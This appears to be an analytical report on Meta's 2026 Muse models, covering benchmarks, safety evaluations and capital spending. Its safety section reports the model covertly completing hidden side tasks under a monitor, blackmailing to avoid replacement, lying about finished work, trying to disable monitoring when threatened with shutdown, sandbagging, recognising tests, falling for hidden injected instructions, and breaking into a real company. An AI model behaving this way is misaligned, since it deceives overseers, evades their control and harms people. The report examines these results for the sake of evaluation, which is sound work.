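Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, closed much of the gap in office work. Artificial Analysis measured a 260-point Elo gain on a newer edition of GDPval-AA, which put the model fifth, above Claude Opus 4.8. Most of Muse Spark's other results barely changed, and its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by a point. It also used more tokens, and its running cost rose from $0.29 to $0.40 per task.

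Meta trained version 1.3 in many different harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and pass it the results. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), Meta's announcement, says this was meant to help the model work with unfamiliar software. Meta also trained it to ask questions when a request was ambiguous and to admit when it was stuck. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 52 percent on a test of handling bank customers' requests, the highest score of any model and up from 35 percent for version 1.2. The article's headline includes the phrase "Meta reaches the frontier".

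The best results, which earned most of this praise, came from a setting called max, which lets the model reason for longer. Only Meta's partners could use it while Meta finished additional safety tests. The version available to everyone scored one point lower on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost $0.55 per task, compared with $0.95 for Sol. At that point, only Anthropic's models scored higher than Meta's best, which at least matched every model from Google. Meta had considered licensing a Google model six months earlier.

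The model's knowledge hardly improved. Artificial Analysis has a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Between the April model and version 1.2, the rate of made-up answers fell from 73 to 28 percent, a large gain for anyone relying on the model, because it had learned not to answer when unsure. But the share of questions it answered correctly also fell, from 45 to 38 percent. Models acquire most of their facts in pretraining, so one would expect this result if Meta had kept the same base model and changed only the later training.

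### Muse Wonder

On 12 October, Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, developed under the codename Watermelon. It trained both at Prometheus, its new data centre in Ohio. Developers could use Muse Wonder, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming product, could use the stronger Muse Wonder Full.

Wang told Axios that Meta's new models were "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world". *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that they matched or beat the latest models from both companies on Meta's own benchmarks, but that nobody had yet confirmed this independently.

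Within a day, Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full had scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. GPT-6 Astra had also scored 53 in September, so the scale had probably not changed much since, and Meta had gained about eight points in six weeks. Wang's description was therefore fair, at least for the tests in the index.

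Meta charged developers $4 per million input tokens for Muse Wonder, over three times the price of Muse Spark 1.3. The Muse Spark series had low prices partly because it used smaller models, and Meta could not keep that price advantage while competing for the top of the index.

The gap is easier to interpret in months than in points on an index that keeps changing. In July, Meta's newest model was level with one that OpenAI had released in early March, so Meta was about four months behind. In September, version 1.3 was level with Claude Fable 5, which AI Stats dates to 9 June, a lag of about three months. Muse Wonder Full beat both of the models that had led the index in September, which cut the lag to about a month. These figures are rough because they depend on when each company chose to release its models, but they support SemiAnalysis's argument in July that Meta's rate of improvement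 mattered more than its starting point.

### What a good base model predicts

Meta described an experiment relevant to interpreting the January memo when it announced the new models. *Muse Wonder* (2026) starts from the common complaint that two models can have similar benchmark scores while one performs much better on unfamiliar tasks.

Meta divided a set of tasks into those it had focused on during post-training and those it had not. It then ran Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort and, for each level, plotted the model's average score on the unfamiliar tasks against its score on the familiar ones. More reasoning raised both scores, and the two models improved on the unfamiliar tasks at a similar rate. But Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark's results would predict for a model with its score on the familiar ones.

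If the results for Muse Spark 1.3 lie close to a straight line,

unfamiliar = a + b × familiar

then the results for Muse Wonder Full lie close to

unfamiliar = a + d + b × familiar

where d is greater than zero. Suppose both models score 70 on the familiar tasks and Muse Spark scores 50 on the others. With d = 5, Muse Wonder Full would score 55. (Again, the numbers are only an illustration.)

Meta attributes the difference to Muse Wonder's larger and stronger base model. In its view, a stronger base lets the skills a model learns in post-training carry over better to tasks it wasn't trained for.

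This is plausible, and many people who use large models a lot have the same impression. But the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. It compares only two models, and Meta changed both the base model and the post-training between them. Meta had trained the new models on a wide range of long tasks, which could have produced some of the same effect. A cleaner experiment would give two different base models identical post-training. Meta also decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar, and because it is selling a new and more expensive model, it has an interest in showing that the model is better in ways ordinary benchmarks miss.

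The experiment also doesn't show whether Muse Wonder's base is stronger because of the better recipe that the December memo described, because Meta used far more computation on it, or both.

If Meta is right, a good base model predicts the finished product's versatility much better than its benchmark scores on release day. Avocado's history fits this. If all four versions of Muse Spark share a base, as seems likely, the same base model trailed Gemini 3.0 in March, was nine points off the lead in July, and was four points off it in September. Nearly everything that changed in between was post-training. Even if Fu was entirely right about the base, readers of her memo could not have predicted which of these positions Meta would end up in.

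The memo was more useful as evidence about what Meta could build next than about Muse Spark itself. A lab that can train one good base model efficiently has a reasonable chance of training a larger one, and Meta did so within a year. In April, Meta had described Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder", meaning it would test each recipe on a smaller model before spending more on a bigger one.

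### Meta's position in December 2026

Muse Wonder held second place too briefly to show much about whether Meta had caught up, because Artificial Analysis replaced its index around the end of October. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, recorded scores from the old index on 24 October and from the new one on 1 November. The new index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, and Artificial Analysis now calculates it from nine tests. Muse Wonder Full's score of 56 on the old index can't be compared with scores on the new one.

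Meanwhile, all three rivals had released new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis placed second on the new index on 17 November. A day later, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon was slightly better than the previous Gemini 4 model and about 17 percent cheaper to run.

Muse Wonder Full was already two points behind Anthropic's best model on the index in October. Unless the new tests suit it unusually well, it is now behind both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Meta may be slightly ahead of Google or slightly behind. It led Google on the index in September, but that was before Gemini 4, and Google has released improved versions every few weeks since.

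Meta no longer appears to be a year behind, as many said it was after Llama 4. Its best model from October is probably one or two releases, or about two to four months, behind the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Zuckerberg promised in January to "steadily push the frontier" over the year, but Meta spent most of the year reaching the frontier and has not yet led the index.

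## What safety tests of the finished model found

On 8 April 2026, the day it released Muse Spark, Meta published new rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The rules, called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Loss of control was a new category, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The test results are in Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, nearly three weeks after the public began using the model.

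Under these rules, Meta first tests a model without its safeguards. If the model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, Meta rates its risk as high and may release it only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". A still higher rating, critical, can also halt development. Wang, the chief AI officer, makes the decision with his director of alignment and risk, even though he also runs the lab that builds the models.

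### Weapons and cyberattacks

Meta ran its most sensitive tests on a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark, which had not gone through alignment training, because a model that refuses a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it. Meta also changed the model's instructions to get past most of the remaining refusals. The tests covered 44 tasks that could hold up someone planning a chemical or biological attack without help. Meta called the model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers averaged at least half the points in an expert's marking scheme.

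Muse Spark reached that level on 30 of the 44 tasks, and Meta rated its risk as high. A leading open-weight model, which Meta doesn't name, reached it on 29, so anyone who could download and run a large model already had access to much of this help. The half-marks threshold is arbitrary. An answer can earn most of the points and still contain a mistake that ruins the attempt, and Meta left such "critical failures" out of the scores because its experts disagreed on how to define them. Meta also tested the model without web access or other tools, and having them would probably have raised the scores.

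Meta filters the training data before pretraining, later trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adds guardrails and monitoring to the Meta AI assistant. In its launch post, Meta credits the filtering with helping the model refuse, but doesn't say what it removed or how much. The helpful-only results suggest that a lot of useful chemistry and biology remained, which is hard to avoid in a model also meant to help chemistry students.

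With its safeguards on, Meta AI refused 98 percent of the 501 prompts in a biosecurity test, compared with 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75 percent for GPT-5.4. The comparison favours Meta because it tested its own complete product but tested the other models through developer interfaces, without their apps' guardrails.

Meta AI's refusal rate stayed above 92 percent under five standard jailbreaks, but Meta had chosen these in advance, and a determined attacker would adapt. In a broader test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that changed its approach over several turns succeeded 45 percent of the time against Muse Spark without the product's guardrails, and 32 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6. Meta plans to explore adaptive attacks in its weapons tests too.

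Meta rated the cybersecurity risk moderate or lower, mainly because Muse Spark wasn't good enough at hacking. The model solved 70 percent of isolated exercises but none of ten attacks that required moving through several computers. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, an outside evaluation, reached the same conclusion.

In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The Next Web's *Meta's AI model hacked a real company during a safety test* (2026) reports that Muse Spark had reached the open internet because the test was misconfigured, and that Meta was the third big lab in three weeks to admit something similar. The break-in shows that a model with a moderate rating can do real damage, and that safety testing is itself risky. One break-in doesn't refute the April rating,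 though, since some companies are badly defended and Meta had released better versions of the model by then.

### Behaviour when nobody is supposed to be watching

To assess the risk of losing control of the model, Meta examined whether Muse Spark could undermine safety tests before release or evade monitoring afterwards. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary job and secretly complete a second task while another AI system watches for the secret task. Muse Spark completed both tasks in 36 percent of attempts without a monitor and 9 percent with one. When the monitor could also read the model's reasoning, the figure fell below 2 percent. Meta's warning level is 60 percent.

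The results of a test called Agentic Misalignment are less reassuring. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that the company plans to replace it, restrict it or change direction, and it can protect its position or goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an employee. Muse Spark acted harmfully in 48 percent of 234 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 51 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Muse Spark was also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading, which worked 11.7 percent of the time on one test, compared with 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

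Meta responded that the April version of its assistant couldn't act independently in these ways, and called its tests of attacks on agents a baseline for future products. This response was reasonable in April, but by August Meta was offering Muse Spark to programmers as an agent.

### What Apollo Research found

Meta gave a nearly finished version of Muse Spark to Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers don't want. In some tests, Apollo gives the model a goal without strongly pushing it to succeed at any cost, and counts how often it lies or conceals something. Muse Spark did so 8 percent of the time on average. It falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 30 percent of the time, and the rate of deception was 15 percent when another agent wanted it to lie.

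Other tests apply more pressure by giving the model a strong incentive to pursue its goal, then letting it find company messages showing that its developers want something else and will shut it down and retrain it if it doesn't comply. The model also learns where to find the settings of the system that monitors it. Meta says Muse Spark tried to disable the monitoring "at significant rates", but gives no number in its account of the test.

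Apollo Research's *Scheming research* states that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognizing that it was being tested) that Apollo had observed. This makes all of the results above harder to interpret. According to Meta, the model often identified scenarios as "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was in a test, and it sometimes named Apollo. Neither Meta's launch post nor Apollo Research's summary gives the rate.

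Evaluation awareness is a common problem, and Muse Spark was an extreme case. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1–2 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 percent for later experimental models. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's own report on that model mentions evaluation awareness as a reason. It isn't clear whether Apollo counted Opus 4.6 when it ranked Muse Spark first.

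### Why awareness weakens the evidence

A behavioural test is useful only if the model acts in much the same way outside it. If a model recognises a share a of the test cases, the test measures

a × (misbehaviour when aware) + (1 − a) × (misbehaviour when unaware),

whereas people who use the model mostly get the unaware behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of cases when it suspects nothing and 2 percent when it suspects a test. (These numbers are invented.) If it suspects a test 80 percent of the time, the measured rate is 5.6 percent, less than a third of the true one.

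This error exists only if awareness affects behaviour, and there is evidence from other models that it does. Hobbhahn reported that suppressing awareness increased covert misbehaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Apollo told Meta it was difficult to determine how far Muse Spark's results reflected "genuine alignment versus strategic evaluation gaming."

Models' awareness of being tested may become harder to detect. Evaluators mostly find it by reading a model's reasoning, according to Apollo Research (2026), which expects more capable models to be better at concealing it. Muse Spark may have been a relatively easy case because its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. When Meta asked it directly whether a task was a safety test, it correctly identified 43 percent of them, about the same as GPT-5.4 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90 percent. It may therefore have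 been no better than its rivals at recognizing tests, but unusually likely to mention them in its reasoning.

### How far Meta's reply goes

Meta decided that Apollo's finding did not justify delaying the release. It used a language model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for mentions of possibly being tested, then compared the answers with and without such mentions. It reported an effect in 3 of 20 alignment tests, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision. The table shows those three tests. Its last column, calculated from Meta's figures, gives the difference between the overall score and the score for answers without such mentions.

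| Test | What the score measures | Share of answers with suspicion | Score with suspicion | Score without | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declining to answer | 8.5% | 82% | 57% | about 2 points |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Making up the content of missing images | 7.0% | 14% | 32% | about 1 point |
| IHEval | Following the right instructions when they conflict | 6.8% | 87% | 82% | less than half a point |

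The model behaved better in all three when it voiced suspicion that it was being tested, but this happened so rarely that the overall scores barely changed. This is decent evidence that voiced suspicion didn't distort the results much.

But "3 of 20" makes the effect sound rarer than it was. Meta's comparison table covers only nine tests, and three of those had 12 or fewer suspicious answers, too few to show much. Three of the other six showed an effect. The table also leaves out Agentic Misalignment, the test most like Apollo's scenarios.

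Meta acknowledges a further weakness in its method. A model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without writing it down, and Meta would then have counted it as unaware, which could hide a real effect. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a study of 32,170 responses, found that test-like wording in a prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than awareness in the model's reasoning did. Six models refused 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often when the prompt came from an evaluation. Meta's results may also have innocent explanations. For example, the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest.

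Muse Spark wrote that it might be in a test in 1 percent of its answers on tests Meta had kept private, compared with 17.6 percent on public tests. Its training data may have included material about the public tests, or Meta's private tests may have been more realistic. Either way, the private tests are better evidence of how the model normally behaves.

Meta's reply is most convincing about its decision to launch the model. In the weapons tests, at most 2.1 percent of Muse Spark's answers included a suspicion that it was being tested. A model trying to look safe in those tests would have to pretend to know less than it did, but Meta had already rated the risk as high and required safeguards.

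Meta found signs that Muse Spark would underperform under pressure. When Meta told it that models with too much dangerous knowledge would be shut down, its accuracy on weapons-related questions fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on general knowledge stayed the same. The drop was statistically significant in two of six question sets. Apollo, which stated the consequences more explicitly, found a 32 percent rate of underperformance. Meta's experiment covered only chemistry and biology. The cybersecurity rating is more vulnerable to underperformance, because Meta gave the lower rating based on the model's poor results.

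Meta's decision to release Muse Spark in its own assistant is defensible, but the company's evidence about the model's honesty is weak. The 8 percent rate of covert behaviour is probably an underestimate, although artificial scenarios can also provoke behaviour that wouldn't occur in normal use. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, published in July, therefore argues against reporting a single scheming score on its own.

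### Safety measures for the later models

Meta published further reports as it extended the series. It kept the same risk ratings for Contemplating mode. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* added tests of whether the model admits earlier misbehaviour, and interviews with the model before and after deployment.

In September, Meta delayed version 1.3's highest reasoning setting for more safety tests. This was sensible because a model that reasons for longer can solve harder problems, so tests at lower settings may miss some of what it can do.

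Meta can't recall weights that people have downloaded since the open release in October, though it can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. Anyone running the downloaded model can also leave out Meta's guardrails and monitoring, and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The April report didn't cover such retraining because it was based on the assumption that users had no access to the weights.

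Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this reason. It said the model met the release thresholds in its framework, by then renamed the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It published detailed results in the model card, but said the full evaluation report would be "available soon". Meta should have published that report first, since it can no longer withdraw the model if outside experts find a serious flaw in the tests. The best argument for the release is that stronger Chinese models were already available to download, so Muse Spark Open probably added little to what an attacker could do.

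Meta says the closed Muse Wonder checks with the user before taking important actions. This is useful in an agent, but it depends on the model correctly identifying which actions are important.

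## What the $115–135 billion pays for

The $115–135 billion was Meta's 2026 spending forecast for the whole company. None of it paid for Avocado's pretraining, which Meta finished before the year began.

The $115–135 billion forecast covers capital expenditures, which don't include researchers' pay. That pay falls under a separate forecast of $162–169 billion for total expenses, which Meta published the same day. Accounts of the capital forecast often treat it as the cost of an AI programme. Fortune (2026), for instance, named talent alongside infrastructure as a main reason for the planned increase.

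### What counts as a capital expenditure

Meta adds together two lines of its cash flow statement: purchases of property and equipment, and principal payments on finance leases. In 2025, the purchases came to $69.69 billion and the principal payments to $2.52 billion, which make up the $72.22 billion that Meta reported. A finance lease is close to buying on credit. Meta uses the asset for much of its life and pays in instalments, and the principal is the part of each instalment that isn't interest.

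The forecast implied that capital expenditures would rise by $43–63 billion in 2026, after a rise of $33 billion in 2025. The increase would be 59 to 87 percent, compared with 84 percent in 2025, so growth was not clearly accelerating in percentage terms. Meta (2025) had warned investors in October that growth in dollars would be "notably larger" in 2026, which already implied a total above $105 billion.

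The table shows how Meta's accounts treat the main costs of building AI.

| Cost | In capital expenditures? | In expenses? |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and chips that Meta buys | Yes | Later, as depreciation |
| Data centres that Meta builds for itself | Yes | Later, as depreciation |
| Data centres that Meta rents under ordinary leases | No | Yes |
| Computing power rented from cloud companies | No | Yes |
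| Electricity | No | Yes |
| Researchers' pay | No | Yes |
| The stake in Scale AI | No | No (it is an investment) |

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years Meta uses it. The expense forecast includes depreciation on equipment Meta bought earlier, so adding it to the capital forecast doesn't give Meta's spending for the year. One forecast can also change without the other. In April Meta raised the capital forecast by $10 billion and left the expense forecast unchanged. A server that arrives late in the year adds little to that year's depreciation, and a building adds none until it opens.

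Meta's expenses also include fees for using other companies' AI models. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the finance chief, listed these "third-party AI token costs" among the reasons expenses had grown.

### Servers, buildings and power

Meta told investors in July that its capital expenditures went on servers, data centres and network infrastructure, but didn't give an amount for each. It did the same in October, according to the translated call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

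Servers are probably the largest item. When Meta raised the forecast in April, it mainly blamed higher component prices, which can add billions to the total only if Meta is buying a great many components. Belcourt, an automated stock-analysis site and not a strong source, interprets "components" as memory chips. It also reports that Meta is developing more than a gigawatt's worth of its own processors with Broadcom and buying from both AMD and Nvidia. Li confirmed the general approach in July, saying that Meta's workloads differ in how much computation, memory and networking they need, and that it had made deals with several chip suppliers so it could match chips to workloads.

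Buildings and servers follow different timetables. Li said Meta was trying to get as much capacity as possible for 2026 and 2027, which means buying servers now. For 2028 and later, it was keeping to the staged approach she had described in October 2025, putting up buildings first and adding servers when needed. Part of the 2026 total therefore pays for servers that will be in use within months, and part pays for buildings that may stand empty for a while. A building stays useful much longer than a chip, so it loses a smaller share of its useful life while it sits idle.

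Electricity is an operating cost, but the equipment that brings power into a data centre and cools the machines is part of the data centre, so it counts as capital spending when Meta owns the building.

It is harder to say how much goes to the superintelligence lab. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that "a substantial amount" of Meta's computing power goes towards training models, but he gave no percentage. The rest runs the core business, the assistant, and products for developers and other companies. These uses increasingly overlap. Earlier in 2026, Meta began using a language model to record the topic and tone of every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram, which helps the recommendation system choose what to show. In the second quarter, it began using Muse models for some of this work. A server that runs a Muse model to sort Instagram videos is using the lab's product to serve the core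 business, so even a precise split would depend partly on how such work is classified.

### Prometheus, Hyperion and El Paso

Companies measure large data centres by the electrical power they can use. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is Meta's first site on that scale. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that it would start operating in 2026, and by October 2026 Meta had trained Muse Wonder there. Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is larger and due later. Meta announced it with plans for two gigawatts by 2030 and said the site could eventually grow to five. Meta plans one gigawatt for its site in El Paso, Texas. When construction began there in October 2025, the company expected the site to open in 2028.

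Outside investors are paying for much of the construction in Louisiana and Texas. For Hyperion, Meta set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025. Blue Owl's funds took 80 percent and Meta kept 20. The venture finances and owns the buildings, including their power and cooling equipment. Meta rents the buildings and fills them with its own servers. On 28 July 2026, Meta announced a venture with BlackRock for El Paso.

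For Hyperion, Meta's capital expenditures include only the servers and whatever else Meta buys for itself. The venture bears the construction costs, and Meta's rent becomes an expense over many years. The partners put the cost of developing the site at $27 billion when they announced the deal. If the venture spends that evenly over five years (an assumption, for scale), more than $5 billion a year stays out of Meta's capital expenditures, or about 4 percent of the January forecast.

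Meta's 2025 accounts show signs of such deals. It paid $2.43 billion for "held-for-sale assets", probably mostly data-centre property it planned to transfer to a partner, and received $2.55 billion as a "Venture distribution" in the fourth quarter. Meta lists both separately from capital expenditures.

Li said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that these ventures are meant to give Meta flexibility, since it can reconsider every four years how much capacity it needs. In return, Meta guarantees to cover some of the investors' loss if it leaves and the buildings turn out to be worth too little. The value of the guarantee falls over time.

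The $115–135 billion leaves out far more spending on ordinary leases and cloud contracts than on the Hyperion venture. According to 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026), Meta's October filing listed about $825 billion of future commitments, up from about $700 billion in July. Of this, $355.7 billion is for data centre and energy facility leases that will start at various dates through 2036. Another $454.5 billion is for purchases that Meta generally can't cancel, including cloud computing, electricity, and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses. Some of the $825 billion will become capital expenditures as Meta takes delivery of equipment or pays off finance leases, but the cloud and electricity contracts won't.

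Meta rents from cloud companies to get computing power sooner. Li said much of the space Meta owns or leases will open only in future years, while the cloud deals add capacity in 2026 and 2027. Capital expenditures alone therefore understate the computing power Meta can use now.

### How the forecast changed during 2026

Meta revised the range each time it published results.

| Results published | Forecast for 2026 | Rise from 2025 | Main reason given | Spending in the quarter just ended |
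|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | 59–87% | The new lab and the core business | $22.1 billion |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | 73–101% | Component prices | $19.8 billion |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | 80–101% | A clearer view of the year | $31.1 billion |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | 87–101% | – | $34.9 billion |

Meta raised the upper limit of its spending range only once, in April, by $10 billion. Meta (2026) attributed the increase to higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", data-centre costs for future years. Most of the extra money therefore went on paying more for the same machines and bought little additional computing power, at least for 2026. By October the bottom of the range had risen to $135 billion, which had been the top in January.

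In July Meta (2026) said it had narrowed the range. Mark Mahaney of Evercore asked Li whether rising costs or faster construction had caused the change. She said, in effect, that neither had, and that Meta had three more months of information and less of the year left to predict. Gerut calls the October change a slight tweak and reports no reason for it, but the same explanation would fit. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) describes the July change as an increase from $130 billion to $145 billion, but those are the two ends of the July range.

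Meta has spent more slowly than its forecast might suggest. Investors had expected $41 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times, but Meta spent $34.9 billion, bringing its nine-month total to $85.8 billion. It has to spend about $49 billion in the last quarter, 41 percent more than in the third, to reach the bottom of its October range, and $59 billion to reach the top.

This is a big jump, but Meta's balance sheet makes it more believable. The value of Meta's property and equipment rose by $49.3 billion in the first half of 2026, after $12.4 billion of depreciation, so Meta must have added roughly $62 billion of assets. It reported only $50.9 billion of capital expenditures for those six months. Most of the difference is probably equipment that Meta had received but not yet paid for, along with finance leases that still had payments remaining. Capital expenditures can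 rise sharply when these payments fall due, even if Meta isn't building any faster.

Meta declined all year to give a spending figure for 2027. In April Li called its planning "very dynamic" and said it had so far kept underestimating its needs (24/7 Wall St., 2026). In July Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley mentioned public comments about doubling capacity in 2027 and asked for early thoughts on the cost. Li again gave no figure, but said near-term capacity was worth more to Meta than later capacity. In October Meta said it would keep investing heavily in both its core business and new AI projects (第一财经, *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元*, 2026).

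Before the July results, analysts expected capital expenditures of $210–215 billion in 2027 and perhaps $265 billion in 2028, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). Meta's contracts also suggest a large rise. It has to pay $121.4 billion in 2027 under agreements it has already signed, and three months earlier that figure was $81.7 billion. These payments include cloud services and power, so they don't set a minimum for capital expenditures.

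### How much of it one training run could use

Meta hasn't published the cost of training any Muse model, so an estimate needs several assumptions. Avocado's pretraining may have taken up to 10²⁵ operations, if it shares a base with Muse Spark Open and Meta trained it on 40 trillion tokens. Suppose each chip did 260 trillion operations per second, as Nvidia's H100s apparently did for Maverick. The run would then have needed

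10²⁵ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 10.7 million chip-hours.

Suppose also that a chip costs $50,000, including its share of the server, the network and the building, and works for five years. Five years is 43,800 hours, so each hour uses up about $1.14 of the purchase price. On these assumptions, Avocado's pretraining used up about $12 million of equipment, or 0.01 percent of $125 billion, the midpoint of the January range.

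Besides the final run, Meta had to pay for small trial models, failed attempts and all the reinforcement learning. If these took nine times as much compute as the final run, the share would still be only 0.1 percent. It would also still be small if the price per chip were wrong by a factor of two.

A training run of 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times Avocado's estimated maximum, would use up about $1.2 billion of equipment, or 1 percent of the budget. But Meta can't wait years for the result, and to finish in 100 days it would need about 445,000 such chips running at once. Those chips would cost $22 billion to buy, nearly a fifth of the budget. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use more than half the power of a one-gigawatt site.

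Newer chips do more work for the same money, so such a run would probably cost less. Meta could also use the machines for something else after the 100-day run. Still, the calculation shows how one model can account for a tiny part of the spending while the wish to train bigger ones drives much of it. In October, Zuckerberg described model training as a large fixed cost, according to 东方财富网's translation. Meta pays that cost once for each model, however many people use it.

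### Spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet

Meta's January forecast was smaller than its main rivals' plans. In early February, Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion in 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast $175–185 billion. Microsoft is harder to compare because its financial year ends in June, but it spent $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025, a rate of $150 billion a year. These plans also grew. 中财网 reports that Alphabet surprised investors a week before Meta's July results by warning of a large further increase.

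The companies' figures don't measure quite the same thing. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins, while Meta counts each instalment when it pays it. Meta's method therefore gives a lower number while a company is expanding.

But Meta has the lowest revenue of the four companies, so its plan was more ambitious than the ranking suggests. The midpoint of the January range was 62 percent of its 2025 revenue.

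Over the past two years Meta has roughly kept pace with the industry. Gerut cites an estimate by Melissa Otto of S&P Global that capital expenditures on tech infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Assuming Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, its share is about 18 percent in both years. Otto estimates that the industry will spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. At the same share, Meta would spend about $215 billion, which is what analysts were already predicting in July. Otto's total probably includes expectations for Meta, so the agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right.

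Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also build data centres for customers, and Meta is a cloud customer. When Meta rents machines from another company, that company records their purchase as a capital expenditure, and Meta records only the rent.

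## Whether Meta can earn the money back

Meta's operations brought in $115.8 billion of cash in 2025, and in January 2026 the company announced plans to spend $115–135 billion that year. If its operating cash flow had stayed the same in 2026, the low end of that range would have used nearly all of it, and the high end would have left Meta about $19 billion short.

Meta's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was $97 billion, 22 percent more than in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). But capital expenditures rose by 71 percent.

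### Free cash flow and debt

Free cash flow is what remains of the cash from operations after capital expenditures. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditures | Free cash flow | Long-term debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 58.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 58.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 83.7 |
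| Third quarter of 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 83.7 |

The fourth quarter will almost certainly be worse. Meta has to spend $49 billion that quarter to reach the bottom of its latest forecast. If operations bring in $38 billion, a little more than in the last quarter of 2025, free cash flow would be between minus $11 billion and minus $21 billion for the quarter, and between zero and minus $10 billion for the whole year.

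Even these figures make Meta's finances look slightly better than they are, because free cash flow leaves out some regular payments. When employees receive shares, Meta keeps part of them and pays the employees' income tax in cash. In the first half of 2026 this cost $8.7 billion, and dividends cost another $2.7 billion. Together, these payments used most of the $13.2 billion of free cash flow for those six months.

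Meta first freed up cash by ending its share buybacks, on which it had spent $26 billion in 2025. It hasn't bought back any shares since the third quarter of that year. It also borrowed $29.9 billion at the end of 2025 and $24.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2024, Meta had about $49 billion more in cash and securities than it owed in long-term debt. By September 2026, it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities and $83.7 billion in debt, figures that also appear in *Meta's Unusual Stock Split Comes With a $60 Billion Twist* (Duprey, 2026).

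Meta's operations produce enough cash in nine months to repay all of that debt, so the company isn't in distress. But the debt figure excludes the leases and cloud contracts Meta has signed for later years, which total far more.

### Selling shares

In May 2026, Meta's managers showed the board forecasts that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) cites a filing of 21 October for these forecasts. Zuckerberg, who controls about 60.6 percent of the votes, had told a committee of independent directors that he wouldn't support any large share sale that reduced his voting power.

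The committee's 33 meetings over eight months led to Class C stock, which carries no votes. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026), once a new charter takes effect on 19 January 2027, every shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they already hold. Distributing the shares to all shareholders creates a market for them, and Meta expects to sell more later.

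The directors thought Meta had enough capital for its current needs. But they worried that Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were raising money for the same purpose and might leave less for Meta.

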